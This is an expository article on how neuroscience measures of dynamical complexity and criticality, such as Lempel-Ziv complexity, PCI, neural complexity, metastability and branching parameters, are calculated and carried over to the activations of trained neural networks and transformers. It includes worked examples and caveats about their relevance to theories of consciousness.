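# Measures of dynamical complexity and criticality applied to the activations of trained neural networks

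## What the measures were made for and how they are carried over to artificial networks

Measures of dynamical complexity and criticality are statistics that describe how varied and how coordinated a system's activity is over time. Neuroscientists calculate them from brain recordings, mostly to distinguish conscious states such as waking and dreaming from unconscious ones such as deep sleep and general anaesthesia. The best known are Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new patterns in a signal; the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which applies that count to the brain's response to a magnetic pulse; neural complexity; metastability; and several estimates of how close the brain is to a critical point, the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Researchers now calculate the same statistics from artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots. The formulas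 can be applied to a network as easily as to a brain, but it is harder to tell whether the result bears on consciousness or only reflects the network's design, its settings and the text it receives.

### The clinical problem

Doctors usually judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by giving a command and watching for a response. This method fails for patients who are aware but cannot hear, understand or move. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, are fully aware, but some can communicate only by moving their eyes up and down.

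Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for hidden awareness in 353 adults at six centres. They asked patients to do mental tasks, such as imagining a game of tennis, and looked for the matching brain activity with a scanner or with electrodes. They found it in 60 (25%) of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, but in only 43 (38%) of the 112 who did respond. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a patient lacks awareness, though passing is strong evidence of it, because the task also demands language, memory and minutes of sustained attention.

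To avoid this difficulty, Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced PCI, a measure that doesn't require the patient to do anything, in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They combined electroencephalography (EEG) with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), two techniques that Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*. EEG records the brain's electrical activity millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. In TMS, a coil held against the head carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds, and the resulting magnetic pulse induces an electric field in the patch of cortex beneath it. The pulse stimulates the cortex without going through the eyes or ears, and the electrodes record the brain's response without the patient having to move.

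Even such a measure has to be calibrated. *Consciousness and complexity*, a review of 182 studies (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021), counts people as conscious if they report an experience at the time, report one after waking, or show minimal but reliable behavioural signs. Researchers therefore base every threshold in this field on human reports and behaviour, including the thresholds doctors apply to patients who can give neither.

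### Integration and differentiation

Most of the measures go back to the dynamic core hypothesis, which the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman published in 1998. Any experience is integrated, because a person sees one scene rather than a separate left half and right half. It is also differentiated, because it is one specific experience out of an enormous number that the person could have had. Tononi and Edelman inferred that the brain activity underlying experience must have both features. Its parts must interact strongly enough to form a whole, and that whole must be capable of many different states.

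Either feature can occur without the other. During a seizure or in deep sleep, many neurons can fire in step, which is integration of a sort, but the pattern is stereotyped. A thousand radios tuned to different stations would produce very varied output with no integration. Sarasso and colleagues point out that measuring the spread of synchronous activity would not detect the lack of variety in the first case, and measuring the randomness of a signal would not detect the lack of integration in the second. Criticality and metastability fit the same scheme. A system locks into complete order at one extreme and breaks up into independent clusters at the other, and its collective states tend to be most varied near the boundary between the two.

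The magnetic pulse helps distinguish causal connections from mere correlation. Activity in two brain areas may rise and fall together only because a third area drives both, which is hard to distinguish from a real connection in a passive recording. If activity spreads from the stimulated spot to other areas, those areas are causally linked to it. PCI is high only when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. Of the 182 studies in the review, 159 only observed the brain. Researchers can also either observe or intervene in artificial networks, where intervention is far easier.

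### Three theoretical positions

Integrated information theory grew out of the dynamic core hypothesis. It starts from properties assumed to be true of every experience and infers what *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) calls the "necessary and sufficient properties" of anything physical that has experiences. The theory identifies the quantity of consciousness with Φ, a number calculated from how the present state of a system and its parts constrains their past and future states. Φ therefore depends on the system's causal structure, regardless of the program it runs.

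Global workspace theory holds that many specialised modules work in parallel and compete for a workspace of limited capacity, which then broadcasts its contents to all the modules. Language agents are programs that add capacities such as memory and planning to a language model. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) argues that, because engineers could build this functional arrangement, language agents might already be conscious, or might easily be made so, if the theory is right.

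Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whether in neurons or in silicon. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes it as a mainstream position in the philosophy of mind, but not the consensus. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with biological views, according to which consciousness depends on properties of living tissue.

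### What a trained network offers for measurement

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the training examples. In a feedforward network, activations pass only from the first layer to the last. A recurrent network also has connections that lead back, so its activations at one step feed into the next. This gives it continuing activity of its own, somewhat like a brain's.

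Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer computes an update to these lists and adds it on:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell})$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the state of all the tokens after $\ell$ layers, a running total known as the residual stream, and $f^{\ell}$ is the update. Part of the update is attention, which gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the layers run again on the longer text.

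Sampling temperature enters only in that last procedure. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the model picks the one with the higher logit about 7 times as often as the other at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as often at 0.5, and fewer than 3 times as often at 2. For a fixed text, every activation in the network is the same at every temperature. Temperature affects later activations only by changing which tokens the network receives as input. Because the activations at each token don't depend on later tokens, a model reading a finished text goes through the same activations, apart from rounding errors, as it did when it wrote that text. An experimenter can therefore hold the text constant and see how much of a "temperature effect" is left.

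Casali and colleagues worked with 60 EEG electrodes outside the skull and had to estimate the sources inside. A trained transformer, by contrast, can be run millions of times and observed completely, as Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Experimenters can also change a single activation and follow the consequences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) defends this style of research as the way to get from correlations to causes. However, nothing in the network determines what should count as a channel, the counterpart of one electrode. It could be a unit, one number in the residual stream or the average of a layer, and the score may depend on the choice.

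### Three kinds of time

All the measures describe how activity changes over time. A brain has only one timeline, but a transformer has three candidates, which Farid, an engineer at the company Leo AI, calls clocks. Depth runs from layer to layer within a single pass through the network, generation runs from token to token as the text grows, and training runs from one weight update to the next. The clocks are nested. Producing one token takes a full pass through the layers, and the weights stay fixed throughout generation.

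Farid draws on about 200 papers to list what fifteen concepts from dynamical systems mean under each notion of time, and marks each entry as proved, measured or conjectured. Two concepts that matter here have very different meanings under different notions of time.

| | Depth | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The state of each token | The text so far | The weights |
| Criticality | Boundary between order and chaos in networks with random starting weights (proved) | A temperature at which the statistics of the text follow power laws (measured) | The "edge of stability", where the steps are almost too large for the curvature of the error surface (measured) |
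| Metastability | Clusters of tokens that persist for a very long time before merging (proved in a simplified model) | Long coherent stretches before the text drifts (conjectured) | Plateaus on which learning stalls (proved in simple models) |

A statement that a language model "is critical" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps count as time, such as layers or generated tokens. A network could be at the boundary between order and chaos across its layers and still produce repetitive text when sampled at a low temperature. The word "metastability" is also ambiguous. Neuroscientists often use it for a specific statistic, the standard deviation over time of how closely the phases of many channels agree. A cluster of tokens that persists for many layers is metastable in the physicist's sense but does not necessarily score highly on that statistic.

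None of the three clocks closely matches brain time. Transformers have between 6 and about 100 layers, so a series taken over depth may hold a dozen values where an EEG recording holds many thousands. Each layer also has its own weights, as if the brain were rewired at every instant. But a disturbance spreads from one part of the network to the next over depth, so depth is the natural place to imitate the magnetic pulse. Generation can produce a series of any length and looks more like a spontaneous recording. But the only route from the last layer back to the first is the chosen token, so the series follows the text closely. The state is also the entire text so far, which only grows, and Farid warns that the system strictly never returns to an earlier state. Training shows how the network developed, and its closest biological counterpart is probably development or learning, which no measure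 of conscious level was designed to track.

### Three tests of theory-relevance

Millière and Buckner argue that psychological tests that work in people may not be valid for language models, because their validity rests on background assumptions about the test-takers that may be false of the models. GPT-3, for example, matched nine-year-old children on standard puzzles about other people's false beliefs, but did much worse when a researcher made small changes to the puzzles. The same objection applies more strongly to complexity measures. In humans, researchers can use reports of experience to check whether a threshold is in the right place. They cannot use a language model's reports this way, because the model learned to produce them from human writing.

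A theory, together with controls, can replace them. A score counts as theory-relevant if it varies with something that matters according to a stated theory of consciousness, once other causes have been ruled out. This requires that the theory predict the score, that the score track the theory's own quantity where that quantity can be calculated, and that the relationship hold after controlling for architecture, temperature and input.

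To use a theory to predict a complexity score, researchers must explain before measuring why the theory implies that score. The indicator method of the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues is a model for the first step. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, they derived 14 computational properties from several theories and checked AI systems against them. Predicting a complexity score also requires a reason why a system with the right property should score high. A successful prediction does not single out one theory. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) observe that the results with PCI fit integrated information theory, weaker versions of it and arguably global workspace theory as well.

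Agreement with the theory's own quantity is the most demanding of the three, and often cannot be checked. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has ever computed Φ, the quantity in integrated information theory, for a real physical system, and it is not even well defined for one. Researchers have instead computed proxies, which are not approximations to Φ. One difficulty is that the theory compares a system with every way of cutting it into parts, and 20 units can be cut in two in 524,287 ways. The comparison with Φ is therefore possible only in very small idealised networks. Global workspace theory is easier to test against because an experimenter can build one agent with a workspace and another without, and see whether their scores differ.

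Controls test for less interesting explanations of a result by using null models, which are systems or datasets that lack the property of interest but keep everything else. To control for architecture, the natural null model is the same network with random weights. Farid measured synchrony in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as how closely its token states point in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the figure rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers. In the trained network, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. Measuring only the last layer of the trained network would therefore show high synchrony, but the untrained network has nearly as much there.

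A study of hardware shows why the tests have to be applied together. In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) ran two Llama language models on emotional and neutral prompts. They calculated Lempel-Ziv complexity, among other statistics, from the processor's power throttling, the moments when the chip slows itself to limit heat or power. For the larger model, a clustering method that used only the complexity score sorted 59% of trials correctly, where chance is 50%. Salvi and Wolfson matched the prompts in length, kept every reply at 50 tokens, and rebooted the machine between conditions. But the emotional prompts were urgent second-person stories in short sentences and the neutral ones were dry, impersonal passages, so wording differed along with emotion. The study also deliberately assumes no theory of consciousness, so it has no basis for predicting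 that throttling should become more or less complex in a conscious machine. In addition, the signal comes from the chip's power management, and the calculation does not use the network's activations.

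## How each measure is calculated

Lempel-Ziv complexity is the simplest of the measures. It works on any sequence of symbols, so Salvi and Wolfson could calculate it from a chip's throttling. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published it in 1976 to describe how complex a finite sequence is. Electrodes and network units produce numbers rather than symbols, so researchers must first convert each channel into zeros and ones.

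### From raw channels to a binary string

In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) cut the recordings into 10-second segments of 25 channels, with 2,500 values per channel. Later EEG studies have followed their procedure.

They began with each channel's amplitude, meaning the size of its oscillation at each moment. The tool for this is the Hilbert transform, which shifts every rhythm in a signal by a quarter of a cycle. When the original wave passes through zero, the shifted copy is at a peak or a trough, so the two together show how large the oscillation is and how far through its cycle it has got. If $x(t)$ is the signal and $\tilde{x}(t)$ the shifted copy, then

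$$x(t) + i\,\tilde{x}(t) = A(t)\,e^{i\theta(t)}$$

where $A(t)$ is the amplitude and $\theta(t)$ the phase. Lempel-Ziv complexity uses the amplitude here, and metastability uses the phase.

Each value became a 1 if it was above its channel's mean amplitude and a 0 otherwise. Finally, the channels were joined moment by moment, with the 25 digits for the first moment followed by the 25 for the second, and so on. For example, if channel A is 0, 1, 1 and channel B is 0, 0, 1, the joined string is 001011. A whole segment became a string of 62,500 digits.

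Because neighbouring digits come from different channels, the score reflects variety across channels as well as over time. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, also scored each channel separately, which leaves only variety over time. (MEG, magnetoencephalography, records the brain's magnetic fields.)

### Counting the patterns

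The 1976 algorithm, or LZ76, goes through the string from left to right and cuts it into blocks. As *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) describes it, each block is the longest match with the text so far, plus one new digit. The match may overlap the block itself. The string 0001101001000101 splits like this:

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101

The first block is 0, since nothing precedes it. The next two digits, 00, match the 00 that starts one place earlier, and the 1 after them completes the second block, 001. The third block, which starts at the fifth digit, is 10, because 1 has already occurred but 10 has not. The fourth is 100, because 10 has occurred but 100 has not, and the fifth is 1000, because 100 has occurred but 1000 has not. The final 101 occurred earlier, at the fifth to seventh digits, but it counts as a block because the string ends there. The complexity $c$ is the number of blocks,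 which is 6.

Longer strings have more blocks, so researchers usually divide by $n/\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of digits. The block count of a random string approaches this value as the string grows:

$$C = \frac{c}{n/\log_2 n}$$

With 16 digits the divisor is 16/4 = 4, so the example scores 1.5. A string of 16 zeros splits into 0 · 000000000000000, so $c$ = 2 and the score is 0.5. The alternating string 0101010101010101 splits into 0 · 1 · 01010101010101, so $c$ = 3 and the score is 0.75. These scores rank the three strings correctly, but the scale is wrong, since a constant string should score about 0 and a random one about 1. For constant strings, this error soon becomes negligible as the length grows. A string of 10,000 zeros still splits into only 2 blocks and scores 0.003.

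The bias persists in much longer strings at the top of the scale. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues, 2013) points out that $n/\log_2 n$ is an upper limit only for extremely long strings. The correction term in Lempel and Ziv's exact limit falls to 0.1 only at about $4 \times 10^{50}$ binary digits, so any real recording can score above 1.

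They also showed that a high score doesn't prove that a string is random. A simple deterministic procedure builds strings with more blocks than typical random strings of the same length. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, yet they score the same as coin tosses. Lempel-Ziv complexity therefore can't distinguish noise from the non-repeating output of a deterministic rule.

### Choices that change the score

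The threshold determines how many ones the string contains. Salvi and Wolfson split their signal at the median, so about half the digits are ones. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for EEG at 3 standard deviations, so ones are rare. If only 1 digit in 100 is a one, a long random string has about 8% as many blocks as it would with equal numbers of zeros and ones. Dividing by this share corrects for the difference. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* confirmed that random strings with different proportions of ones then score 1.

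Splitting at the mean or median may also bias the score towards slow rhythms, according to *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*. If slow waves are the largest part of a signal, they determine when it crosses the threshold, so small, fast ripples on top of them often don't affect the string.

The order of the digits affects the score even when the number of ones stays the same. Sorting the worked example gives 0000000000111111, which has 3 blocks instead of 6. Reordering the channels can also change the score, because it changes which digits are neighbours. Electrodes have positions on the head, but the units in a hidden layer have no natural order, since an engineer can renumber them, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. A score that depends on the numbering partly reflects an arbitrary choice, so it helps to repeat the calculation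 with several random orders.

Length affects the score even after some kinds of normalisation. *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience* divides the block count by $n$ alone, which gives a random string of 1,000 digits a score of about 0.10 and one of a million digits about 0.05. Scores normalised this way are not comparable between series of different lengths. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* uses 10-second segments because shorter ones distort the score.

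Schartner and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing each string's score by the score of the same digits in random order. One shuffle was enough for their strings, because the scores of 50 different shuffles varied by less than 0.002%. This sets random activity at 1 for any length, but it fails for a unit whose activation never changes. Such a unit gives a string of zeros, which shuffling doesn't change, so the ratio is 1, the same as for pure noise. Anyone who scores units one at a time has to leave these units out.

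Phase-randomised data give a stricter comparison. The researcher breaks the signal into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its size, and adds the waves back together. The result is noise with the same mix of slow and fast rhythms as the original. Schartner and colleagues (2017) used this to check whether a difference between two states came only from a change in rhythms. If it did, the difference would disappear or reverse after they divided each state's score by the score of its phase-randomised version.

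The choice of compressor matters most for short series, such as one taken over a network's layers, where it could decide the result. Lempel and Ziv published a second algorithm in 1978, LZ78, which keeps a dictionary of phrases and forms each new one by adding a digit to an existing entry. It splits the worked example into 7 phrases (0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000, 101), but it also finds 7 in the alternating string and 6 in the string of zeros, so it barely separates regular from irregular strings at this length. With 10,000 zeros, LZ78 gives 141 phrases and LZ76 gives 2. Schartner and colleagues got almost identical results from several implementations on their long EEG strings.

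### The perturbational complexity index

PCI applies the same count to the response to a pulse. Casali and colleagues typically gave about 200 pulses per session and averaged the responses, so activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancelled out. They estimated the currents at many points, or sources, in the cortex from this average. They used the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse.

The next step is to decide which of these currents are real responses. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, describe the procedure as they applied it to a simulated brain of 998 regions:

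1. Rescale each region's activity by the mean and standard deviation of its activity before the pulse.
2. Draw values at random from the period before the pulse and average them across trials, as if they were a response.
3. Record the largest average, ignoring its sign, found in any region.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and set the threshold at the level that only 5% of these largest values exceed.

Taking the largest value from all regions makes the threshold strict. With 998 regions and hundreds of time points, setting a separate threshold for each value would produce thousands of false responses.

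Values beyond the threshold become ones in a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each moment. Casali and colleagues then sorted the rows by their total activity. Sorting is a practical substitute for finding the ordering with the lowest complexity, because even 20 rows have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. Sorting is also one reason PCI values are lower than the scores for spontaneous EEG. Schartner and colleagues, who didn't sort their channels, got scores within 25% of the value for random data, even under anaesthesia.

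If the matrix has $L$ entries and $c_L$ is its Lempel-Ziv complexity, then

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c_L \log_2 L}{L\,H(L)}, \qquad H(L) = -p_1\log_2 p_1 - (1-p_1)\log_2(1-p_1)$$

where $p_1$ is the fraction of ones. $H(L)$ is the source entropy, the average unpredictability of a single entry in bits. It is 1 when half the entries are ones, 0.29 when 5% are, and 0 when all entries are the same. A random matrix of 10,000 entries would contain roughly 750 patterns if half the entries were ones, but only about 215 if 5% were. Dividing by the source entropy puts both at 1, so PCI depends mainly on the variety of the response and much less on its extent.

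The same division makes PCI unreliable for very weak responses. If only one entry out of 10,000 is a one, the matrix has 3 blocks when joined into one string, but the source entropy is only 0.0015, so the formula gives 2.7, far above the value for a random matrix. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI is reliable only when the pulse produces a significant response, and the same condition should apply to a network in which a small disturbance soon dies out.

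Other researchers have changed the calculation but kept the name. *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes*, which used a brain model, replaced the statistical test with a fixed threshold of 2 standard deviations. Breyton and colleagues, who also used a model, divided the complexity in the 10 seconds after a stimulus by the complexity of the same simulation without it. Their score can reach 5, and a value of 1 means that the stimulus did not change the complexity. Casali's thresholds for patients don't apply to either version. Artificial networks need a further change because a language model's activations are the same every time it processes a given text. The experimenter has to create the baseline variation needed to calculate a threshold, for example by using many different texts.

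Virmani and Nagaraj (2016), in *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information*, object that PCI has no formal link to integration and differentiation, and that it uses the averaged response to stimulating one region. To calculate their alternative, $\Phi^C$, they feed each unit in turn a random series and then a constant one, and measure how much the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the other units differs between the two. In networks of three to five logic gates, $\Phi^C$ gave a similar ranking to the average of Φ, the measure from integrated information theory. This is direct evidence that $\Phi^C$ is related to Φ, but only for very small networks.

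### Neural complexity and O-information

Neural complexity, a specific formula that Tononi, Sporns and Edelman introduced in 1994, measures the balance of integration and differentiation more directly. Researchers also use the term loosely. For example, *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* applies it to measures that include Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The formula starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a system's state. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and two separate coins have 2 bits. If the parts of a system depend on each other, the entropy of the whole is less than the sum of the entropies of the parts. The shortfall is the multi-information:

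$$I(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X)$$

Here $X$ is the whole system, $X_i$ is one of its $n$ units and $H$ is entropy. Neural complexity compares the multi-information of small groups with what they would have if it grew in proportion to group size:

$$C_N(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\frac{k}{n}\,I(X) - \langle I(X^{k})\rangle\right]$$

The angle brackets denote the average over all groups of $k$ units. $C_N$ is high when small groups are nearly independent but the whole is strongly interdependent.

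Two systems of three bits show how the formula works. In the first, all three bits are copies of one coin toss. Each bit has 1 bit of entropy and so does the whole, so $I(X)$ = 3 − 1 = 2. Single bits have no multi-information and pairs have 1 bit. The terms of the sum are

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 0\right) + \left(\tfrac{4}{3} - 1\right) + (2 - 2) = 1$$

In the second system, the first two bits are separate coin tosses and the third is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The whole has 2 bits of entropy, so $I(X)$ = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two of the bits are independent, so pairs have no multi-information, and the sum is

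$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - 0\right) + \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 0\right) + (1 - 1) = 1$$

Both systems score 1 bit because in each of them any two bits determine the third. The copies are redundant because one bit is enough to determine the other two, whereas the XOR triple is synergistic because one bit alone gives no information about either of the others.

O-information, a more recent measure, separates the two cases:

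$$\Omega(X) = (n-2)\,H(X) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\right]$$

$X_{-i}$ is the system without unit $i$. For the copies, $\Omega$ = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. For the XOR triple, $\Omega$ = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. $\Omega$ is positive when redundancy exceeds synergy and negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. A value of 0 can mean that the units are independent or that redundancy and synergy cancel out.

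| System of three bits | Entropy of the whole | Multi-information | Neural complexity | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate coin tosses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three copies of one toss | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Two tosses and their XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both measures are hard to apply to real data. Neural complexity is a sum over every group of units, and 20 units form more than a million groups, so researchers usually sample them. Both measures also require the probabilities of the system's joint states, and no recording is long enough to estimate these for hundreds of units. Researchers often assume instead that activity follows a multivariate normal distribution, which lets them calculate both measures from the correlations between pairs of units. But every pair in the XOR triple has a correlation of 0, so this method would give a value of 0 for both neural complexity and O-information.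 If a network computes functions such as XOR, the method can miss the interactions that distinguish it from a set of unrelated units.

Gaglioti and colleagues use functional complexity, which takes less computation and depends only on how the correlations are distributed. It is low if they are all near 0 or all near 1, and high if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also has the same value for the XOR triple as for three coins.

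### Metastability

None of the calculations so far looks at whether channels move in and out of step. Metastability measures this from the phases that the Hilbert transform provides. Imagine each channel's phase as the hand of a clock. The Kuramoto order parameter, which takes its name from the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, is the length of the average hand:

$$R(t) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j(t)}\right|$$

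If all $N$ hands point the same way, $R$ is 1. If they point evenly in all directions, they cancel out and $R$ is 0. Metastability is the standard deviation of $R$ over the $T$ moments of the recording:

$$\sigma_R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(t)-\bar{R}\right)^2}$$

Two channels with the same rhythm, a quarter of a cycle apart, have an $R$ of 0.71 at every moment and therefore a metastability of 0. If one runs slightly faster, they drift in and out of step, $R$ moves back and forth between 0 and 1, and metastability is about 0.31. The highest possible value is 0.5, for a system that spends half its time at $R$ = 0 and half at $R$ = 1. Some studies report the variance of $R$ instead of its standard deviation, which would be 0.09 in the drifting example.

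Neither channel influences the other in that example, so metastability alone is not evidence of interaction. Unrelated noise also scores above 0 by chance, so a score is hard to interpret without that baseline. A phase is only meaningful for a signal with a fairly clear rhythm, so neuroscientists usually filter their recordings to a narrow frequency band before computing it. A network unit's activation may jump from token to token with no rhythm. The Hilbert transform will still return a phase, but that phase may not correspond to anything in the network.

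Schartner and colleagues used a simulation to test whether variety in synchrony is the same as variety in amplitude. They simulated 8 communities of 32 oscillators and varied the delay in the coupling between communities, which moved the system from almost no synchrony to almost complete synchrony. For each setting they calculated Lempel-Ziv complexity and synchrony coalition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the set of synchronous channels is over time. Two channels count as synchronous if their phases differ by less than about 45 degrees. Synchrony coalition entropy was low at both extremes and peaked in between, where synchronous groups formed and dissolved. Lempel-Ziv complexity was lowest at the setting where this entropy peaked. A system can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other, so a study that reports only one describes the system's dynamics incompletely.

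### Avalanches and the branching parameter

Measures of criticality, unlike metastability, are meant to locate the boundary between order and disorder. One group of them uses avalanches, which are unbroken runs of steps with at least one active unit. If the number of active units at successive steps is 0, 2, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the series contains two avalanches. The first has a size of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and a duration of 3 steps, and the second has a size and duration of 1. In a network whose units are rarely silent, the avalanches depend heavily on the threshold that separates active from inactive.

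At a critical point, avalanches have no typical size. The probabilities of a size $S$ and a duration $D$ follow power laws, and so does the average size of avalanches of a given duration:

$$P(S) \propto S^{-\tau_s}, \qquad P(D) \propto D^{-\tau_d}, \qquad \langle S\rangle(D) \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The three exponents are connected. The chance that an avalanche is larger than $S$ falls as $S^{-(\tau_s-1)}$, and the chance that it lasts longer than $D$ falls as $D^{-(\tau_d-1)}$. If size grows with duration as $S = D^{\gamma}$, these must describe the same avalanches, which is only possible if

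$$\gamma = \frac{\tau_d - 1}{\tau_s - 1}$$

In mean-field theory, the simplest case, activity spreads without its branches ever meeting. The exponents for avalanche size and duration are then $\tau_s = 3/2$ and $\tau_d = 2$, so $\gamma = (\tau_d - 1)/(\tau_s - 1) = 1/0.5 = 2$. With these exponents, a tenth as many avalanches exceed a size threshold when it is raised 100-fold, or a duration threshold when it is raised 10-fold. An avalanche that lasts 10 times as long is, on average, 100 times as large. Researchers also estimate $\gamma$ separately from the data and check whether it agrees with the formula. This test is stricter than finding a single power law, because processes that are not critical can also produce one.

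The branching parameter, $m$, describes the same boundary from one step to the next. It is the average number of units that one active unit activates. If $A_t$ is the number of active units at step $t$ and $h$ is the average number that outside input activates at each step, the expected activity at the next step is

$$E[A_{t+1} \mid A_t] = m A_t + h$$

If $m$ is below 1, activity dies out without input, and if it is above 1, it tends to grow. At exactly 1 each active unit replaces itself on average. Below 1, the traces of a disturbance fade by a factor of $m$ at every step, which gives a timescale of

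$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln m}$$

This is about 9.5 steps when $m$ is 0.9 and 99.5 steps when it is 0.99, so small errors in $m$ near the critical point change the number of steps a lot. The equation also explains quasi-criticality. With constant input $h$, activity settles at $h/(1-m)$. If $h$ is 1, this level is 10 units for $m$ = 0.9 and 100 for $m$ = 0.99. It grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1, so a system with constant input can be stable near the critical point but not at it.

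The obvious way to estimate $m$ is to plot activity at each step against activity at the previous step and take the slope. This fails if the researcher records only some of the units, because the sample is a noisy indicator of total activity and noise flattens the slope. The multistep regression estimator, which Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann published in 2018, solves the problem by comparing activity across many different intervals. For an interval of $k$ steps the slope is

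$$r_k = b\,m^k$$

where $b$ is an unknown constant that depends on the sampling but not on the interval. Suppose that $m$ is 0.99 and that sampling halves every slope. The slope is then 0.495 over one step, 0.490 over two and 0.183 over 100. Taking the first figure as $m$ would suggest a timescale of 1.4 steps instead of 99.5. But each slope is 0.99 times the one before, so fitting the whole curve recovers the right value. The method assumes that the input has a steady average. If the input itself drifts slowly, as the topic of a text might, the slopes also decline slowly and $m$ seems closer to 1 than it is.

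### Long-range correlations and sensitivity to small differences

Detrended fluctuation analysis looks for another sign of criticality, fluctuations that remain correlated over long periods. The first step is to subtract the mean from a signal and form a running total. The researcher divides the total into windows of $w$ steps, fits a straight line in each and calculates $F(w)$, the typical distance between the total and the line. This is repeated for many window lengths. If

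$$F(w) \propto w^{\alpha}$$

the exponent $\alpha$ measures the correlations. For uncorrelated noise it is 0.5, so windows 100 times as long have fluctuations 10 times as large. A value between 0.5 and 1 means that high values tend to follow high values even over long intervals. At 0.8, for example, windows 100 times as long have fluctuations about 40 times as large.

Gaglioti and colleagues applied the method to the amplitude of simulated brain rhythms, using 50 window lengths from half a second to 50 seconds. This hundredfold range is impossible over a transformer's layers but possible over generated tokens if the text is long enough. If the shortest window is 10 tokens, the longest must be 1,000, and the text must be several times longer than that.

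The Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$, measures what happens to small differences. Take two copies of a system in almost the same state, with a distance of $\delta_0$ between them, and let both run for $t$ steps. The exponent is the average rate of exponential growth in that distance, measured over a very long run that starts from a very small difference:

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

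If the distance grows by 10% a step, the exponent $\lambda$ is ln 1.1, or about 0.095, and a difference of one millionth grows to more than one hundredth after 100 steps. The exponent is positive when the system is chaotic, negative when differences shrink and 0 at the edge of chaos. Like PCI, it requires an intervention or a good model of the system. In an artificial network, a researcher changes one activation slightly, runs the network again and measures the distance between the two runs at every later layer. A transformer has too few layers for a long-run limit, so the result is an average growth rate over those layers.

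The edge of chaos concerns differences between two runs, while the critical point for avalanches concerns the amount of activity in one run. The two coincide in a simple linear system, where differences are multiplied by $m$ at each step, so $\lambda = \ln m$. In other systems they may lie in different places, so researchers who claim criticality should specify which one they measured.

Lempel-Ziv complexity has no fixed relationship to either boundary. Estevez-Rams and colleagues calculated it for the logistic map, a one-line equation in which each value depends only on the previous one:

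$$x_{t+1} = 1 - r x_t^2$$

At $r$ = 1.8, the map is chaotic and produces 0.58 bits of new information per step. At $r$ ≈ 1.4012, the edge of chaos, it produces none, so the normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity falls towards 0 as the series gets longer. But *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* cites research in which the complexity peaked at the edge of chaos. A high Lempel-Ziv score can therefore occur near criticality or far from it, depending on the system.

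### What each measure gives for simple kinds of activity

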